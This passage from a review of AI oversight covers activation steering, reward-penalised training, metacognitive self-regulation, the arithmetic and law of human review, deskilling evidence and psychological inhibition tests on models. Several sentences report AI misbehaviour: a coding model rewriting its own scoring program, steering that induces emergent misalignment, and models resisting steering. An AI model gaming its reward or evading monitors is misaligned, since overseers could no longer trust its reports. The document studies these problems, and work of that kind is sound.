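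Similar behaviour can also come from quite different interventions. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained steering methods to imitate the effect of a written prompt on small Llama and Qwen models. Some methods closely reproduced the activations that the prompt caused, even though their vectors had little in common. Treating any one vector as the model's "flattery direction" would therefore be a mistake.

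The value of steering depends partly on how well prompting works. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) always includes prompting as a baseline because it is simple and flexible. Steering usually outperformed prompting in tests by Cheng and Amo Alonso and by Buurmeijer and colleagues, but they tried only one or two prompts per task, on small language models and a robot model that responds poorly to small changes in wording. Stronger models follow instructions better, so steering's advantage may shrink. Any user can also write a prompt, while steering requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide.

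Strong interventions have side effects. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a PID controller that measures the error as a robot moves. The controller caps the strength of its correction because stronger interventions made the robot worse at its task. It may therefore reach that cap before it reaches the target.

Steering can also cause harm beyond the behaviour it is meant to change. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) built vectors from the differences between fine-tuned models and their original versions. It added them while the model read a prompt and produced the first three tokens of its answer, then tested the models on harmful requests. The paper concludes that steering can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows from a narrow change. The vectors came from fine-tuned models, so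 the result may not extend to an ordinary correction for tone, but it is a reason for tests of steering to measure more than the feature the engineer meant to change. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) defines success with separate tolerances for the intended effect, effects on other behaviour and the size of the intervention.

These experiments used open models, mostly small ones, so they do not show how well the methods would work on the strongest models of late 2026. Researchers have also found that some models resist steering, which is relevant to whether models monitor themselves.

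### Training as the slowest loop

A runtime controller changes the activations for one reply. Training, the slowest loop in Amo Alonso and Pavone's account, affects every later reply.

In reinforcement learning, which scores only complete outputs, developers usually subtract a penalty so that the model does not chase the reward too far from its earlier behaviour. The training signal for an output is then

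*R* − *β* log(*π*/*π*ref)

where *R* is the reward, *π* is the probability that the current model gives the output, *π*ref is the probability that an earlier reference model gives it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an output earns a reward of 1 and *β* is 0.1. If the current model is 100 times as likely as the reference model to give that output, the penalty is about 0.46 and the signal drops to 0.54.

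The reward works as an imperfect sensor. What people want from a chatbot is hard to measure directly, so developers often train a second model to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe two ways this sensor fails. The first is that it can become outdated. If raters in spring liked long answers but users by autumn want short ones, the reward will still score long answers higher. In one study they cite, giving older preferences exponentially less weight limited the damage, while a standard training method got worse as preferences changed.

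The model can also exploit the reward, as in the coding experiment where it rewrote its own scoring program. The penalty limits how far the model can drift from its reference towards such behaviour, but it cannot correct a reward that sets the wrong target.

A runtime sensor has the advantage that nothing trains the model to fool it while the weights stay fixed. That advantage would disappear if developers put the sensor's reading into the reward, because training would then favour any change that improved the reading, even if the behaviour stayed as bad as before.

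Controllers that run at different speeds can also interfere with one another. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that every controller they describe was designed for only one axis. A controller inside the model's layers might keep replies formal even after the user's next message asks for a friendlier tone. Industrial plants handle this with layered controllers, in which a slow loop sets the target for a faster one. Nobody has yet built such a system for a generative model.

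### Self-governance through metacognition

*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) makes a related proposal, based on psychology, that developers should judge generative AI by how well it regulates its own activity as well as by how well it performs tasks. Metacognition here means monitoring one's own processing and using the findings to regulate it. The term does not imply that a model is conscious. Other software, users or an organisation can carry out part of the regulation.

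Proponents of this view divide feedback control into four functions. Monitoring tracks something about the system's activity, such as its uncertainty. Evaluation determines what that means for the task, control changes what the system does next, and adaptation applies what was learned to later behaviour. A chatbot that reports 60% confidence and then answers as usual is only monitoring itself. It would be regulating itself if the low confidence led it to look for evidence or decline to answer.

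Ji and colleagues also distinguish three levels at which a design can fail. The computational level concerns what the system should monitor and why, and the algorithmic level concerns how it does so. The ecological level, which has no counterpart in the steering rule, concerns whether the result is useful to the people and institutions around the system. For example, a design can fail at this level if its warnings are accurate but appear where nobody reads them.

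Ji and colleagues' main example is a loan applicant turned down by an automated system. Software can calculate the smallest change that would reverse the decision, say an extra £3,000 of income a year. Like the steering rule, this calculation is weak because it considers only what would satisfy the classifier. The applicant may have no way to earn more, the lender may change its model before they do, or the lender may not honour the advice. Ji and colleagues want the system to assess these points and then decide whether to give, qualify, revise or withhold the recommendation, or pass it to someone else.

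Proponents of this view answer three objections. The first is that the word "metacognition" treats software as human, and they reply that they define it by function. The second is that metacognition has to mean slow, resource-intensive deliberation. They disagree, because good regulation includes judging when to stop. The third is that the framework has no natural limit once it includes users and institutions. They reply that a further layer of regulation can determine how much regulation is worthwhile.

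That last reply shifts the difficulty to deciding which outputs are good enough. The framework says that a system should stop at the first output that is sufficient for the goal within the limits of the setting, but it gives no way to measure "sufficient". It comes from a position paper that reports no experiments. Its underlying concept is also unsettled, since *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models and conflicting evidence on whether they have it. For the loan applicant, somebody still has to decide what the system should measure before it gives advice, and who is responsible for the advice if the measurement is wrong.

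## The view that human review restores reliability

Supporters of human review would give both jobs to a person. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues against this safeguard but describes it as the one most often proposed for AI in high-stakes work. Providers of commercial chatbots leave much of the reviewing to users. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these providers warn of mistakes and recommend checking important information.

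### What a person adds

The main argument about accuracy is that people and models make different mistakes. Suppose that an AI gets 10% of its answers wrong and that a person working alone would also get 10% wrong. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1% of questions. On another 18%, one is right and the other wrong, and their disagreement shows that the question needs a closer look. Half of those are the person's own mistakes, so the gain depends on working out which answer is right. If both err on the same 10%, comparing their answers may reveal very little. (How far the errors overlap in practice is a question for experiments on people working with AI.)

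Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which used software called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of the fraud findings the software made alone were wrong. When a person reviewed the findings, 44% were wrong, which is still a very bad error rate for fraud accusations. The comparison was not controlled, so the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

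A reviewer may also have information that the AI lacks. For example, a program may calculate the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. That is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions or a patient at a clinic that has no blood. A physician who knows this can adjust the estimate or choose another treatment.

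A person can also refuse to go ahead, or can take over, as a pilot does when an autopilot sends the plane into a dive. A person can also answer for the result. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this requires the system's behaviour to trace back to a human who understood it and could influence it. A manager who can do neither does not meet this condition, whatever their job title.

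Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a law might put a person in the loop, and several have little to do with accuracy. For example, a person can give reasons for a decision or show respect for the dignity of the people it affects. An experiment that showed no gain in accuracy would not refute these arguments.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person also leaves good outputs alone, and the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

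One of their examples is a radiologist who uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans. The software highlights suspect areas and gives a probability of bleeding. Monitoring works only if the right information reaches the radiologist in time and they notice the relevant signs and interpret them correctly. Intervention works only if the radiologist understands the situation correctly and has the authority, skill and willingness to act. A workable intervention must also exist, since correcting a report achieves little if a surgeon has already acted on it.

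Organisations sometimes set up human oversight without giving the overseers authority to change how a system is used. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor.

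The overseer's condition also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier list of four requirements: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, self-control (which rules out a tired or drunk overseer) and the intention to do the job well. In the paper's workshops, experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

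Even a careful reviewer cannot see a fault that shows up only across thousands of cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore want at least three layers of oversight, in which some people correct single outputs as they appear, developers watch for trends and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. The researchers filled in a template applying this framework to each of four cases: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They did not measure how many errors the overseers would catch.

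### The arithmetic of review

Three numbers determine what review does to the error rate. The AI's own error rate is *e*. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer detects and repairs. The false correction rate, *f*, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. The final errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

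final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a reviewer has a catch rate of 60% and a false correction rate of 5%, and the AI produces 1,000 outputs. If 200 are wrong, the reviewer repairs 120 and leaves 80, but spoils 40 of the 800 correct ones. That makes 120 errors, so review cuts the error rate from 20% to 12%. Now suppose a better AI gets only 20 wrong. The same reviewer repairs 12 and leaves 8, but spoils 49 of the 980 correct ones. That makes 57 errors, so review raises the error rate from 2% to 5.7%.

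A reviewer who repairs 60% of an AI's wrong outputs (*d*) and spoils 5% of its correct ones (*f*) leaves its error rate (*e*) unchanged when *ed* = (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for *e* gives *f*/(*d* + *f*), or 0.05/0.65, which is about 7.7%. Review by this person improves reliability if the AI errs more often than that and reduces it if the AI errs less often.

As models improve, reviewers must therefore become more careful about overruling them. This reviewer would help the AI that errs 2% of the time only if they spoiled fewer than about 1.2% of correct outputs. Their catch rate may also fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. If the catch rate fell to 30%, the break-even error rate would rise to about 14%.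 But a reviewer who learns that the model is usually right may overrule it less often, which would lower the false correction rate too. Actual catch rates have to be measured in experiments.

The catch rate depends on both noticing errors and repairing them properly. Someone who notices 80% of the errors and repairs 80% of those has a catch rate of 64%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) separates the two steps in a simulation of SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, in which AI flags possible payment errors and people correct them. With AI flags and ordinary review combined, 24 jurisdictions reached the target when people corrected 60% of the real errors the AI flagged, and 27 did when people corrected all of them.

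Counting every error equally can give the wrong answer about whether review helps, because some errors do more harm than others. A missed cancer, for example, is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. If *H* is the average harm of the errors a reviewer repairs and *h* the average harm of the ones they introduce, review reduces total harm when *edH* is greater than (1 − *e*)*fh*. For the AI with a 2% error rate, review nearly triples the number of errors but still reduces total harm if *H* is more than about four times *h*. For the AI with a 20% error rate, review lowers the number of errors but increases total harm if the errors it introduces are more than three times as harmful as the ones it removes.

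Review takes time as well. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and never spoils a correct one. Checking saves time overall only if the AI's error rate is above *κ*/(*c* − *R*), where *κ* is the average time needed to find an error when there is one, *c* is the time lost later if an error is missed, and *R* is the time needed to repair an error. If these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%.

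Above that threshold, a better model makes the work faster but not more accurate. A worker who knows the error rate responds to a better model by checking less, so the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%. The exact result depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors.

The worker also has to know the error rate. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, which may not behave like people, by having them check drafts with nine figures each. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

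### Six designs for review

Organisations can use a reviewer in several ways, each of which assumes something different about the person:

| Design | What the person does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Accepts or refuses each output | Time to judge it, and real freedom to refuse |
| Review and editing | Reads a draft and repairs it | The ability to spot faults, including omissions, without adding new ones |
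| Second reading | Judges the same case separately | Independence from the AI's answer, and different mistakes |
| Referral of uncertain cases | Handles only the cases that the system passes on | Enough skill for the hard cases, and a system that passes on the right ones |
| Live monitoring with a stop | Watches the system and interrupts it | Sustained attention, and enough time to react |
| Sampling audit | Checks a share of past outputs | Harm that can wait for the audit, and a large enough sample |

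The error formula fits best when people review and edit outputs. When they can only approve or refuse an output, refusing a wrong one prevents harm but does not supply a right one, and refusing a good one delays or denies a service.

Referring only some outputs for review has an advantage over checking everything, because the reviewer cannot spoil outputs they never see. Suppose the AI that gets 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong refers 100 outputs, including 10 of the errors. The same reviewer repairs 6 of those errors, leaves 4, and spoils 4 or 5 of the 90 correct outputs. With the 10 errors that were not referred, the total is 18 or 19, compared with 57 when the reviewer checks everything.

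The benefit of human review depends on referring the right cases. The EDPS paper warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still continue, unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case to a person. Systems of similar accuracy can also differ in how much review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of cases and the other for 29.6%.

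Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use experts' judgements to decide which AI answers need expert review. One AI component writes an answer and another scores it and suggests revisions, sometimes over several attempts. Experts first judge a sample of the answers that passed. A statistical test then sets the score an answer needs and the number of attempts allowed, so that the error rate among released answers is unlikely to exceed a chosen limit. Answers that do not reach the required score within the allowed attempts go to an expert.

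Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit. As expert judgements accumulated, the share of questions that the AI handled without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. Experts still had to handle about three-quarters of the questions, and the guarantee holds only while the AI and the mix of questions stay the same.

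Live monitoring requires the fastest reactions. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot crashed fatally after failing to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky. The EDPS paper uses this case to argue that human judgement helps in such situations only if the person has time to react and an interface that supports quick action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the person also needs a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one.

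An audit avoids the time pressure but may need a large sample. In Lijo's example, a worker should stop checking only if the AI's error rate is below 0.85%. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

Organisations can also combine designs. They might audit routine decisions, monitor for exceptions, and require approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

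### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and organisations cannot avoid the restriction by fabricating human involvement. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), a decision still counts as automated if, for example, someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result.

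Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their intended use. A generative model that screens job applicants could fall under it, while the same model booking a flight normally would not. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

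- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

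For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk.

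Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and no maximum false correction rate. It requires conditions that let overseers stay aware of automation bias, but not evidence that awareness reduces it. A European standard, EN 18229-1, should turn the legal duties into engineering methods, but it had not yet been published when VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* appeared in February 2026.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was originally due to apply to uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement on 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, and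 left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. Systems already in use before those dates must comply only if their designs later change significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must all comply by 2 August 2030.

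## The view that human review gives less protection than it promises

Sceptics accept that reviewers make a system more reliable when they catch its errors. But they doubt that reviewers can keep catching enough errors to be useful, because that takes practice, attention and time, and automation tends to reduce all three. This argument is much older than generative AI.

### The ironies of automation

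*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants under automatic control, is the classic statement of this view. Designers who see human operators as unreliable automate what they can, which leaves the operators mostly to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but the operator has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand every day.

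An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use. An operator who is out of practice has to wait for feedback after each action, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or their own mistake. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills.

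After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a thermostat runs the boiler longer as a house loses more heat, so the room stays at 20 °C until the boiler can no longer keep it warm enough.

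If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, its operators have no obvious basis for rejecting any of those decisions. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". That is too strong as a general rule, because some reviewers know something the system does not, such as a physician who knows that a patient refuses transfusions. But the objection holds where the reviewer has no such information.

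### Oversight as cover for faulty systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, applied this argument to government. The paper surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Some policies restricted decisions made solely by machines, some let officials overrule an algorithm, and some required "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely. Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies required.

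People sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes make decisions worse by overruling them. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates. But Green cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Most of this evidence concerns risk scores and other predictions, so it may not apply to reviewers of generated text.

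Green's other objection is that a promise of human review can make a faulty system look acceptable. COMPAS is a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use its scores in sentencing, provided that they kept their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences. If the court doubted the program's accuracy, it should have examined the program more closely instead of relying on judges to correct it.

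Human review can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief later blamed sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen the system.

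Michigan's fraud software illustrates both objections. Nearly half of the fraud findings a person reviewed were still wrong, so an agency that treated review as enough protection would have kept making false accusations.

### Agents and the people who oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents makes these problems worse. Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, checking results and anticipating harm. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them. Some developers cope by assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. (Users may also fall into the habit of approving whatever an agent asks.)

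Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence or weigh alternatives themselves, and beginners may never learn the skills they need to judge its work. Developers often use human approval as a training signal, which could make this problem worse. If tired reviewers approve any fluent summary, training will favour fluent summaries over ones that invite scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and cite evidence for parts of it.

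One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is a reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they can't adapt. There is little evidence from real workplaces. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

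### Evidence on loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI weakens professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and afterwards used it only on some days. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

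The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But AI may not have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In a comment for the Science Media Centre (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might be responsible. The fall was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects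 are.

A newer trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

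| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods after the researchers adjusted for differences among doctors and among patients. However, the trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23%. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have masked a loss.

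Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, but the Norwegian doctors were tested after AI had been taken away. If that explains the difference, it is little reassurance about human review, because people who review AI output every day are in the same position as the Polish doctors.

Short experiments outside medicine have found that people perform worse soon after AI help ends. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading-comprehension experiment with 168 people. On the last three problems, which everyone did without AI, those who had used it earlier solved 76% on average, compared with 89% for the control group. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved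 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to do so.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns that people who used AI may score lower than a comparison group because they learned less, so a lower score does not prove that they lost a skill. The form of help also matters. In one experiment Trattner cites, school pupils with unrestricted AI later did worse in mathematics than pupils without it, but a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided this harm. Another experiment, on decision-making, found no later loss.

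There is fairly good evidence that AI help can reduce learning and short-term performance, but only weak evidence that experts lose skills permanently. Most of these studies also measured how well people do a task alone, not how well they catch an AI's errors. The study closest to a test of review, which Trattner describes, had people judge claims with AI help over four weeks. Their accuracy on new items just after using the AI fell from week to week, but the study had no comparison group without AI.

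### When checking means doing the work again

Even reviewers who keep all their skills need time. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks, writing about policing, argue that review of general-purpose AI cannot deliver both the time savings and the safety that its supporters promise. An officer who gets a risk score from a program can add context that the program lacks, but a language model that summarises a case file does the analyst's own work. To check whether the summary leaves out something important, a reviewer has to know the file already or read it, and reading it uses up the time that the summary was meant to save.

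When an AI's output needs no repair, using it saves the time a person would have taken to do the task, minus the time spent checking. For an analysis that takes four hours to write, using the AI saves nothing if checking also takes four hours, but saves 3 hours and 50 minutes if checking takes ten minutes. Relins and Birks are right about tasks that take about as long to check as to do, but their argument fails where checking is much quicker.

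The clearest example is in mathematics. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October with its post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its accuracy does not decline over a long proof, as a human reviewer's can through fatigue, or over time through loss of skill.

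People then need to check the statement that Lean proved, not each step of the proof. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" to include all odd numbers, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The proof would be valid but would not prove the actual conjecture. Checking the definitions takes expertise, but far less work than finding or retracing a long proof.

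This works because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as correct before anyone starts. Most other work allows only partial checks:

| Work | What a quick check can settle | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Whether every step is valid | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Computer code | Whether it passes its tests | Faults and needs that the tests do not cover |
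| Legal brief | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether they support the argument, and what is missing |
| Summary of a case file | Whether names, dates and quotations match the file | Omissions, emphasis and relevance |
| Risk assessment | Whether the arithmetic is right | Whether the judgement is sound, which may never become clear |

Code falls between the extremes. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which AI-written programs that passed their tests were often still unfit for use. For case summaries, risk assessments, medical advice and hiring recommendations, no checker covers the faults that matter most. People may disagree about what a good answer is, or learn only much later whether it was right. Review can still be quick if the reviewer knows the case well. An officer who interviewed a witness will notice if the summary leaves that witness out, but officers need a summary most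 when they have not read the file.

### What the sceptics would do instead

Bainbridge recommends that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, train on a simulator. Failures of automatic systems should be obvious. If people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

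Mitchell and colleagues want similar support for people who oversee AI. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing. At important moments, the software could prompt them to state the assumption behind an approval. Employers could rotate staff, have them do some work without AI, and make sure nobody reviews output they would benefit from approving. They could also plant known errors to measure what share reviewers catch. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Employers would therefore need to tell reviewers afterwards which errors were planted. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

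Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before a government agency could use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence, which Article 14 does not require, that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

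For policing, Relins and Birks would prefer narrow tools where available, and would pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is enough evidence about how it behaves in particular police tasks. Gathering that evidence could take a long time, because results from one task may reveal little about another. Forces could collect some of it without acting on the AI's output, for instance by running a model on closed cases.

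Machine checks can relieve reviewers of work that requires no judgement, such as confirming that a cited case exists. But Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. A lawyer who no longer looks up each citation has more time to check the brief for omissions, but may read fewer of the cases that would help them find any.

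## Do models monitor themselves and hold back wrong responses?

Human reviewers would have fewer errors to catch if models detected and suppressed their own. People do this partly by holding back habitual responses and sensing when something has gone wrong. Researchers have adapted psychological tests of both abilities for language models. They have also altered models' activations to test whether the models can detect the change.

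### Ignoring the wrong cue

The Stroop test measures inhibition, the ability to suppress a habitual response in favour of the one the task requires. People see a colour word printed in a different colour and name the colour of the ink. In the flanker task, the distraction comes from neighbouring symbols. One version, described in *Moving From Bilingual Traits to States*, shows a row of arrows such as → → ← → →, and participants report the direction of the middle one. They answer more slowly when the outer arrows point the other way.

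In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open models (two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2) a flanker task with letters. The right answer was "A" if the middle letter was X or C, and "L" if it was B or V. In BBCBB, the middle letter calls for "A" but its neighbours call for "L". The models were almost perfect when all the letters called for the same answer. When the letters conflicted, they were right only about 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 96% for people and 50% for guessing. However, the models may have had trouble finding the middle of the string, which is a different problem from failing to ignore the neighbours.

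In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, giving text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open models. The models had 0.36 to 141 billion parameters and came from families including Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1. On the Stroop task, the models' average accuracy fell from 92.6% when the word and colour matched to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting trials, models answered with the distracting word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

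Larger models did better. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than it did in people. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points less to 14 points more, so these models may be as good as people or clearly worse. In a go/no-go task, which requires a response to one colour and none to another, none of the nine models responded when it should have held back, while people did so on 21.4% of such trials.

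The text versions leave out much of what makes these tasks hard for people. They replace the coloured ink with a written label, so the model receives the colour and the distracting word as text. There is no time pressure and no reaction time to measure. Hou and colleagues also compared the models with people who had taken the original tasks, because nobody had taken the text versions. The Stroop scores therefore measure how well a model follows an instruction about which of two words to report. This resembles inhibition, but it may not depend on the same process.

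Models that accept images can take a test closer to the original. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested six such models on 100 coloured words, and they reported the ink colour in 24% to 97% of cases. The question, "What color is the word in this image?", was deliberately ambiguous, so some errors may reflect a different interpretation of it. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions handled the conflict better.

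Accuracy can also hide interference. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told models that "doctor" meant "forest" in a certain document, then asked for a word related to "doctor". The right answer was "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". The measure was

*S* = ln *P*(forest) − ln *P*(hospital)

where *P* is the probability the model gives each word. For a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, *S* was about 8.0. When a neutral word such as "class" replaced "doctor", *S* averaged 16.6. The model therefore favoured "forest" over "hospital" by about 3,000 to 1 in the first case and 17 million to 1 in the second. It preferred the right word both times, but the familiar meaning had used up much of the margin. On average, familiar meanings reduced the margin in all 11 open models and variants tested, which had one to nine billion parameters.

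### Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong

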